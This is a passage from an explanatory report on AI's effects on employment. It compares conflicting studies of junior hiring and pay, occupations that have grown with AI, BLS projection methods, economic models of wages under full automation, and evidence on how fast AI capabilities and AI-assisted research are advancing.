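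Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same equation to ADP's records and got the opposite result. When the equation included both AI exposure and suitability for remote work, the junior share of new hires in 2025, relative to 2019, was 1.5 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of AI exposure. Occupations more suited to remote work showed no such decline. Since the equations match, the disagreement must come from the data or from how the studies defined junior workers, which one did by age and the other by the seniority of the job. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to remote work, so remote work remains a possible explanation.

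The studies of pay only partly conflict. The Census study found a 13 per cent fall in graduates' earnings, but this figure includes people who moved to lower-paying sectors. The Stanford team measured base pay within the firms in ADP's data and found no clear relationship between AI exposure and starting pay for young recruits. Both findings can be true if the remaining jobs pay as much as before but fewer graduates get them.

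The Stanford results are harder to reconcile with those of Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, who found that wages fell in exposed occupations while employment did not detectably change. The two teams agree that total employment in these occupations has held up, but they disagree about pay. The ADP data may miss some of the decline because base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which are a large part of earnings in many exposed occupations. Among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay did grow slightly more slowly in exposed occupations, and this was true of older workers too.

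The timing of the decline is also in dispute. Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, Tucker found that hiring of young people fell immediately after ChatGPT's release that November, and the Stanford team's comparison within firms showed a clear decline only from 2024. These studies measured unemployment, hiring or employment, which need not change together. But generative AI cannot have affected any of them before employers used it or expected to use it. In Denmark, only 15 per cent of surveyed firms used any AI in 2023, compared with 43 per cent in 2025. A decline that began in 2024 and is still growing fits this rise in use much better than one that began in 2022.

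## Occupations that have grown with AI, 2022–2026

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that most research on AI and employment covers occupations that already have their own statistics, so it can miss jobs that AI creates. Demand has risen for people who develop AI systems or adapt them to particular businesses, and for people who build and power data centres. AI may also raise demand in older occupations by making their output cheaper or better, though this is harder to measure. Official figures come mostly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). For the newest kinds of work, many counts come from companies with an interest in the results.

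### Developing AI and adapting it to businesses

Data scientist is the official occupation closest to machine-learning work. The United States had 245,900 data scientists in 2024, according to BLS's *Data Scientists*. They typically need at least a bachelor's degree in a subject such as statistics or computer science. Their median pay was $120,230 in 2025, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*, compared with $50,980 for all workers. California had the most, with 36,850, according to BioSpace's *Data Scientist Fourth Fastest-Growing U.S. Job, Says BLS*. Insurers employ almost as many data scientists as computer-services firms do, and many of these jobs have little to do with building AI.

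About 40,000 people work as computer and information research scientists, developing new technologies including AI. They usually need a master's degree, and their median pay was $140,910 in 2024.

Machine-learning engineers are harder to count. O*NET OnLine's *Data Scientists* lists two specialities, business intelligence analysts and clinical data managers, but not machine-learning engineers. Official figures probably include them among data scientists and software developers.

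Counts of job advertisements are much larger. The consultancy PwC found more than 1 million American advertisements in 2025 that required AI skills, 66 per cent more than in 2024, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Is Reshaping U.S. Jobs and Skills, Creating a Two-Track Labor Market* (2026). Many of these may be for ordinary jobs in which the employer wants someone who can use AI tools, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people work on AI itself.

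Some firms advertise for "GenAI integrators", who introduce generative AI into their work. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used these advertisements to identify firms that had adopted AI, and found that these firms then hired fewer junior workers. An AI project that creates a job for an integrator may therefore also reduce openings for junior workers.

Existing staff do some of this work too. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a later version of their Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that employers had created new tasks in producing content, overseeing AI and integrating it into their operations. Occupational statistics would miss most of these tasks. They also found that workers who adopted chatbots moved into better-paid occupations where the tools were more useful, but too few did so to change average earnings.

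### Labelling data and supplying expert answers

AI developers pay people to label data, correct a model's mistakes and judge the quality of its answers. This work, called data annotation, supported nearly 200,000 "flexible earning opportunities" in the United States in 2024, according to Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025). The industry had only about 9,000 full-time employees. Scale AI, which sells annotation, commissioned the study.

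An earning opportunity may be a few hours' work. Oxford Economics put the American annotation market at $2.7–5.0 billion in 2024. Divided among 200,000 people, that is $13,500 to $25,000 each, before the annotation companies take their share. In a survey of about 900 annotators, 84 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree. Scale AI's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025) reports that 94 per cent also had other work, studies or caring responsibilities, and describes the income as supplemental.

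Other evidence suggests that many annotators depend on the money. In a study led by the labour researcher Tim Newman and reported by the news site Futurism, about 86 per cent of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year, and nearly a quarter relied on public assistance. One person with a doctorate, unable to find a career job, applied for annotation work at $55 an hour, far more than cashier work or substitute teaching had paid. The two surveys may have reached different people, but their results are compatible, since someone can have a degree and a second job and still struggle to pay the bills.

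### Building and powering data centres

Data centres create work for people without degrees, such as electricians. BLS's *Electricians* counts 821,000 electricians in 2025, two-thirds of them employed by electrical contractors, and gives their median pay as $63,190. Most start with a high-school diploma and train for four or five years as paid apprentices, and most states require a licence. BLS expects 75,900 more electricians by 2035, a rise of 9 per cent, partly because data centres use so much power that the grid will need upgrading. These figures include electricians who wire homes, shops and factories, so they do not show how many have jobs because of AI.

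Some of the fastest-growing energy occupations are small. In BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026), the number of solar panel installers rises by 36.5 per cent between 2025 and 2035 and the number of wind turbine technicians by 29.5 per cent, but together they gain fewer than 15,000 jobs. Utilities as a whole gain 58,800 jobs, and the industry that runs data centres and hosts websites gains 120,400. Factories that make fibre-optic cable also benefit.

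Rainey reports that manufacturing added only 13,000 jobs in November 2026, with help from investment in AI, and construction added 8,000. Changes that small in a single month could easily be noise. Construction jobs at a data centre also end when it is finished, although electricians can move on to other buildings.

### Older occupations that may benefit

When AI lowers a firm's costs, the firm may sell more and hire more people, including in occupations that AI does not affect directly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that AI reduced demand for exposed occupations within firms, but that growth at the firms using AI offset most of the decline. To separate cause from effect, the study used firms' historical recruiting links to universities, which influence how easily a firm can adopt AI. As with robots in France, some of the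 growth at adopting firms may come at the expense of rivals.

In *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects software developers to gain 267,700 jobs (15.8 per cent), more than any other occupation on its list of those affected by AI and information technology. It attributes this partly to research on AI, but mainly to the growing number of products that contain software. It expects computer programmers to become a smaller share of the workforce, because software automates some of their work and other computer occupations take over some of the rest. Some of the growth in developers' jobs may therefore be work that programmers used to do.

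Some other expected gains come from problems that technology creates. BLS forecasts 52,100 more information security analysts by 2034 because of the growing threat of cyberattacks, although AI will make them more efficient. It also expects training specialists to benefit as employers teach their staff to use AI.

### Job advertisements after ChatGPT

In the working paper *Displacement or Complementarity?*, Chen, Srinivasan and Zakerinia used nearly all American job vacancies from 2019 to March 2025 to compare changes in demand for two kinds of occupation. They had ChatGPT judge whether generative AI could automate each of more than 19,000 tasks. They classed an occupation as prone to automation if it consisted largely of structured, repetitive tasks that AI could do, and as prone to augmentation, or complementary use, if it combined such tasks with others that still needed a person. Financial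 analysts fall into the second group because AI can process market data for them, but they still make the investment decisions.

After ChatGPT's release, job advertisements fell by 13 per cent in automation-prone occupations and rose by 20 per cent in augmentation-prone ones, according to *Enhance or Eliminate?* (2026), a Harvard Business School article republished by the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. Advertisements in automation-prone occupations also listed 7 per cent fewer skills, while those in augmentation-prone occupations listed more AI skills, such as writing prompts.

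These results point in the same direction as the payroll evidence that young people's employment fell most in occupations where users hand whole tasks to AI. It is less clear that AI caused the changes. Demand for microbiologists and clinical neuropsychologists, two of the article's other examples of augmentation-prone occupations, may have grown because of medical research and an ageing population.

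The fall in automation-prone occupations may also have started too early for generative AI to explain it. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?*, a 2026 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that advertisements for exposed occupations began to fall relative to others before 2022. Its exposure score gives extra weight to tasks that people hand over to Claude, so it resembles the Harvard measure of automation. The decline did not clearly speed up after ChatGPT's release, and the gap stopped widening after 2023. A comparison of averages before and after the release would therefore attribute some of the earlier decline to ChatGPT.

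The New York team also found that advertisements for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations moved roughly in parallel. This is hard to reconcile with the fall in young people's employment in payroll data, unless employers still advertise junior positions but fill fewer of them, or fill them with older applicants.

By contrast, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found no significant effect of AI on job advertisements or layoffs in exposed occupations, although the average American worker put the chance of losing a job to generative AI within two years at 20 per cent. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, found no reduction in advertisements at firms or in industries that use AI more. They looked at total advertisements, so a firm that replaced ten advertisements for clerks with ten for engineers would show no change.

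Neither the New York study nor these two tested the 20 per cent rise in augmentation-prone occupations. According to Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, Goldman Sachs economists found that openings fell below their pre-pandemic level in occupations where AI can replace workers, and fell more gradually where it complements them or has little effect. This result and the Harvard figure can both be right if the Harvard figure measures growth relative to other occupations. In that case, complementary occupations have held up better in a weak market, but the figure would not show that AI has created jobs in them.

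### How the official projections work

BLS expects total employment to grow by 5.9 million, or 3.5 per cent, between 2025 and 2035, after growth of 10.9 per cent in the previous decade. Private health care and social assistance is projected to gain the most jobs, more than 2.2 million, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Professional, scientific and technical services are projected to add 926,700 jobs, partly because of demand for AI systems. BLS expects employment of data scientists to grow by 34.6 per cent.

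Office and administrative support loses 752,100 jobs, more than any other group. Within it, customer service representatives lose 141,800, and the number of data entry keyers falls by 26 per cent, as TechInformed reports. BLS does not attribute every decline to AI. It expects data entry to shrink partly because of older character-recognition software, and telephone operators to lose work to automated phone systems.

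To make these projections, BLS forecasts the labour force and the economy's total output, then output and employment in each industry. It divides each industry's jobs among occupations according to past staffing patterns and adjusts the shares where it expects a change. For example, it reduces the share of insurance claims adjusters because it expects AI to automate much of their work. BLS staff chose which occupations to study for effects of AI using exposure scores from Felten and colleagues, and later those from Eloundou and colleagues. BLS adjusts for AI only where it finds convincing evidence of change. These adjustments are mostly in computing, media, business, office and legal work, according to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*.

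Two assumptions limit what the BLS projections can show about AI. BLS assumes full employment in 2035, so its projections cannot show mass unemployment. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the projected number of jobs would not change. BLS also assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and acknowledges that its method is unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. The projections therefore describe a future in which AI affects employment much as earlier technologies did.

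### Early results

The earlier projections, for 2024 to 2034, already look too optimistic for some occupations. The table compares them with employment in the official annual survey of employers.

| Occupation | Forecast change, 2024–34 | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | −5.5% | −4.8% in one year, to May 2025 |
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | −1.6% | −1.8% in one year, to May 2025 |
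| Credit authorisers, checkers and clerks | −6.2% | −26.2% in three years, to May 2025 |
| Broadcast announcers and disc jockeys | −5.5% | −20.8% in three years, to May 2025 |
| Sales engineers | +5.5% | −13.2% in three years, to May 2025 |

General secretaries lost 31,030 jobs in one year, slightly more than the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had forecast for the decade. Customer service representatives lost 130,180, or 85 per cent of the loss forecast for ten years. The comparison is rough, because the survey leaves out the self-employed and the three-year changes began before the forecast period. These occupations are also among those with the largest losses, so they are weak evidence of the projections' overall accuracy. BLS has nevertheless hardly changed its outlook for office work, since its earlier edition projected that office support would lose 761,900 jobs.

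Employment in 18 occupations that BLS identified in 2024 as likely to be affected by AI fell by 0.2 per cent in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 per cent. The Daily Herald notes that the fall is larger without medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with health care. Employment in the other 17 occupations fell by 1.6 per cent, or nearly 150,000 jobs.

### New jobs and the people who lost old ones

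Few of the growing roles are new occupations. Electricians and software developers are long established, and "artificial intelligence specialist" entered the census index of job titles in 2000. Machine-learning engineer and GenAI integrator are better described as new titles for specialised software and consulting work. Expert data annotation is closer to being a new occupation, because people did not previously earn money by correcting a model's answers in chemistry or law, but most annotators do it in short projects alongside other work. Integration work may also be temporary, since a firm needs less of it once its systems are running.

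Displaced office workers cannot easily enter these jobs. A customer service representative without a degree would need several years at university to become a data scientist, or a four- or five-year apprenticeship to become an electrician. Annotation requires no long retraining, but most annotators are graduates. The work may suit young graduates who cannot find a first job, though it offers them little security.

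The gains are also small compared with the losses. BLS forecast 82,500 more data scientists between 2024 and 2034, and 75,900 more electricians between 2025 and 2035. Together that is about 158,000 jobs in roughly a decade, while customer service alone lost 130,180 in a year. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. Not all of these losses and forecast gains are due to AI. The gains would be much larger if the forecast of 267,700 more software developers proved right, but employment of young developers has been falling since ChatGPT's release.

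## If machines can also do the new tasks

In the task model, new tasks restore labour's share of income because people do them first. If machines can do them more cheaply from the start, the share in the earlier example stays at 57 per cent instead of returning to 60. Firms will then hire people for the new work only if wages fall below the cost of the machines. The 2025 version of the model avoids a worse outcome only by assuming that every group of workers keeps some tasks of its own.

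In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) doubt that new tasks are really new. They divide work into much smaller pieces than O*NET does, such as recalling a fact or reading a facial expression. Writing prompts for AI, a seemingly new task, consists of defining a result, writing, reading and judging, all of which people did before. Machines that can do every piece might therefore do the new combination too. They might also fail to combine the pieces. Anthropic found that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer, based on the records behind the Anthropic Economic Index.

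### Wages set by the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, drops the assumption that some tasks belong to people. The model describes an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that people know how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work, including physical work. The quantity of one type of work, X, is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power used and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. AGI makes α finite for all work, though it can be so high that automation isn't worthwhile.

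Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only if that work expands or becomes ever more valuable. Energy and food production are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo suggests hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

In the model, computing power grows without limit but the number of people does not. If only people did a bottleneck task, its price would rise until computers were the cheaper option, so machines eventually do at least part of every bottleneck task. From then on, an hour of someone's work is worth the computing power needed to replace it. People may still do some supplementary work without machines, but they earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise firms would automate the work.

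Suppose that replacing a worker takes 10 units of computing power and each unit produces $2 worth of output an hour. The wage is then $20 an hour. With 100 workers and 1,000 units of computing power, labour receives half of all income. With 99,000 units, the wage is still $20 an hour, but labour receives only 1 per cent of income.

Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. If they did not, a group of workers could produce more by withdrawing to a zone without AGI and working as before. The result applies only to total wages, so some groups can still lose, and it fails if land or energy is also scarce. The economy "before AGI" in the proof has no computing power, so total pay could still fall below today's level.

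How wages change during the transition also depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, automation is gradual and total wages rise throughout. If the limit is knowledge of how to automate, each discovery destroys jobs at once, and a group that loses its last protected task takes an immediate pay cut. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all computers together match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. That suggests computing power is still scarce, although an AI system may need far more or far less of it than a brain does for the same task.

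### Automation against capital accumulation

Korinek and Suh examine what happens as an economy approaches full automation. In their model, machines can do a share Φ (phi) of tasks, and only people can do the rest. Capital, K, spreads over the automated tasks, and labour, L, over the others. People are scarce, and earn more than machines, as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

As Φ rises, displaced workers crowd into fewer tasks. Once the condition fails, there are more workers than those tasks need, so some go back to competing directly with machines, and a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns.

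In one example, Korinek and Suh assume ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.2, which makes tasks strongly complementary. Their formulas give the following results, with output and the wage both starting at 1.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
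| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation raises pay almost sevenfold and then cuts it by 85 per cent, while output never falls. Years of rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that wages will keep rising. The wage ends at the level it would have in an economy without capital, the same kind of floor as in Restrepo's proof.

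The example holds capital fixed. As in the task model, wages recover some of the loss when firms build more machines. When few human tasks are left, the right-hand side of the condition grows at about the rate at which those tasks disappear. Wages therefore fall unless capital grows at least that fast. The table applies Korinek and Suh's long-run formulas, with an elasticity of 0.5 and capital that can grow by up to 18 per cent a year.

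| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Grow by 2% a year | Settles at 57% |
| 5% | Grow by 10% a year | Settles at 29% |
| 12% | Grow by 12% a year | Approaches zero |
| 20% | Fall to the return on capital and stay there | Approaches zero |

Faster automation means faster wage growth as long as the rate of automation is no more than 9 per cent a year. Between 9 and 18 per cent, faster automation slows wage growth because capital cannot keep up, and above 18 per cent wages collapse. The paper states that labour's share approaches one in the middle range, which cannot be right when output grows faster than wages. These cut-offs are very generous because they are based on households saving 56 per cent of income. If capital could grow by only 4 per cent a year, the cut-offs would be 2 and 4 per cent.

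All of this assumes an endless supply of harder tasks. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse however much people save. In a simulation where machines take 20 years to reach that limit, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If machines take five years, wages collapse after about three years. In another simulation, automation is rapid at first and then moves slowly through the many difficult tasks that remain. Wages collapse in that case too, but start to recover around the ninth year.

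Fixed resources make the outlook for wages worse. When a tenth of income goes to a fixed resource such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even if automation proceeds at only 1 per cent a year. Automated research has the opposite effect, because better technology raises both wages and the returns to machines. Korinek and Suh do not combine fixed resources and automated research in one model.

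### Tasks that remain human

Optimists reply that the tasks machines can't do will limit how quickly the whole job gets done. Suppose a software project takes 50 hours of writing and 50 of review. If AI reduces the writing to 5 hours, the project still takes 55, and even instant writing would only halve the total. Reviewers become the scarce input. At Anthropic, human code review has already become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

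*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) extends this argument to the whole economy. In that paper, the cost of human checking limits growth, so people move into setting goals, verifying results and accepting liability. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes a similar case for physical work. Moravec's paradox is that some things people find easy, such as walking over rough ground, are very hard for machines. If even one essential physical task were impossible to automate, people would keep working however much computing power there was.

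Korinek and Suh's formulas and parameters imply that if 5 per cent of tasks stayed human permanently, wages would eventually reach more than thirty times their starting level, though only after capital had grown at least seventyfold. Such a small share is enough because every other task depends on it.

Restrepo replies that high pay for a bottleneck task makes it worth automating. The optimistic result holds only if there are tasks that machines can never do and that displaced workers can. Neither code review nor physical work is an obvious candidate for permanently escaping automation. When Korinek and Suh allow for different levels of skill, a shrinking group at the top earns ever more while everyone else earns the return on capital.

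Customers' preference for human workers may protect jobs for longer than the technical difficulty of automating them does. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society reserves for people, such as priest and judge, and find that enough of them would keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. Restrepo is sceptical, arguing that few people would insist on a human therapist if an AI one matched the best in the world and was always available. His argument is persuasive for customers who want to get better, but less so for those who want a person's company, which computing power can't supply.

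Whether such preferences would sustain wage growth depends on how much people spend on human services as they get richer. Korinek and Suh's formula treats every task as a bottleneck, so spending on human-only work keeps rising. If human company is supplementary in Restrepo's sense, people will still pay for it, but its price will stop rising. Neither model provides evidence on how much people would spend.

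Slow adoption would also help workers, because wages in these models depend on how much automation firms actually carry out, and delay gives capital time to accumulate. Laws could slow adoption by reserving some legal work for people. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth, lists this kind of limit as a possible future addition. Korinek and Suh calculate that a government trying to maximise wage growth in the 20-year scenario would start slowing automation around year 14. Wages would then keep growing, but the economy would eventually give up almost all of its potential output.

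### Acemoglu's forecast of small effects

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than about 0.7 per cent over ten years. He multiplied three estimates: the share of tasks exposed to AI, weighted by their value (about 20 per cent), the share of those tasks that firms would find profitable to automate within a decade (about 23 per cent), and the average cost saving on the automated tasks (about 15 per cent).

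The forecast covers the ten years to 2034, so it is too early to check, but its inputs already look dated. The estimate of cost savings came from early experiments with writers and customer-support agents, and the 23 per cent figure came from a study of computer vision. If firms automated half of the exposed tasks and saved 30 per cent, the gain would be 3 per cent. That is four times the forecast, but still far below the growth in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios.

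The calculation also leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of research, where the newest evidence is most at odds with a small effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a doubling rules out the strongest bottleneck views among economists, because a shortage of computing power for experiments didn't prevent the speedup, though it could still slow research later. The doubling concerns one company's models, so it doesn't refute a forecast for the whole economy.

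### Longer tasks and more of the research

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or increases about tenfold each year.

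The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

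Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code in September, and that its engineers contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Claude also led an estimated 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to figures accompanying Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

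People led more than 99 per cent of this work in February and 74 per cent six months later. If human tasks disappeared that quickly across the economy, the rate would be well above the 18 per cent a year at which wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. No comparable measure exists for other industries.

The figures also support the bottleneck argument, since a 45-fold increase in code went with only a doubling in the pace of improvement. Some of the extra code may be of little value, and people still need time to choose what to build and to check it. But AI is taking over some of the choosing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test that compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice matched or beat the researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64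 per cent in April 2026.

### Why software may be a special case

Tests can show within seconds whether a program works. AI developers use these results to train models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check. A teacher or manager may wait months to learn whether a decision was right, and may never know what the alternative would have achieved.

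METR's latest tests included some work of this kind. Staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

Everyday work is messier than a test, even in software companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The figures imply that AI reaches 80 per cent reliability only on internal tasks up to about 12 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because those estimates are extrapolated from a different index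 and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But an employer deciding whether to replace someone needs reliability on the tasks that come up at work, and if a model succeeds only half the time, a person still has to catch the failures.

AI systems also face unusually few obstacles in software work. The code, its history and the tools to change it are all on a computer, and engineers at an AI company are quick to adopt new models. When Anthropic weighted tasks by Claude's success rate and their importance to the job, data entry keyers and database architects were among the occupations where Claude could do a large part of the work. Progress in software does little to help AI with the physical part of jobs like the plumber's in the earlier example, and a hospital or a court may require a qualified person to approve even a correct answer from AI.
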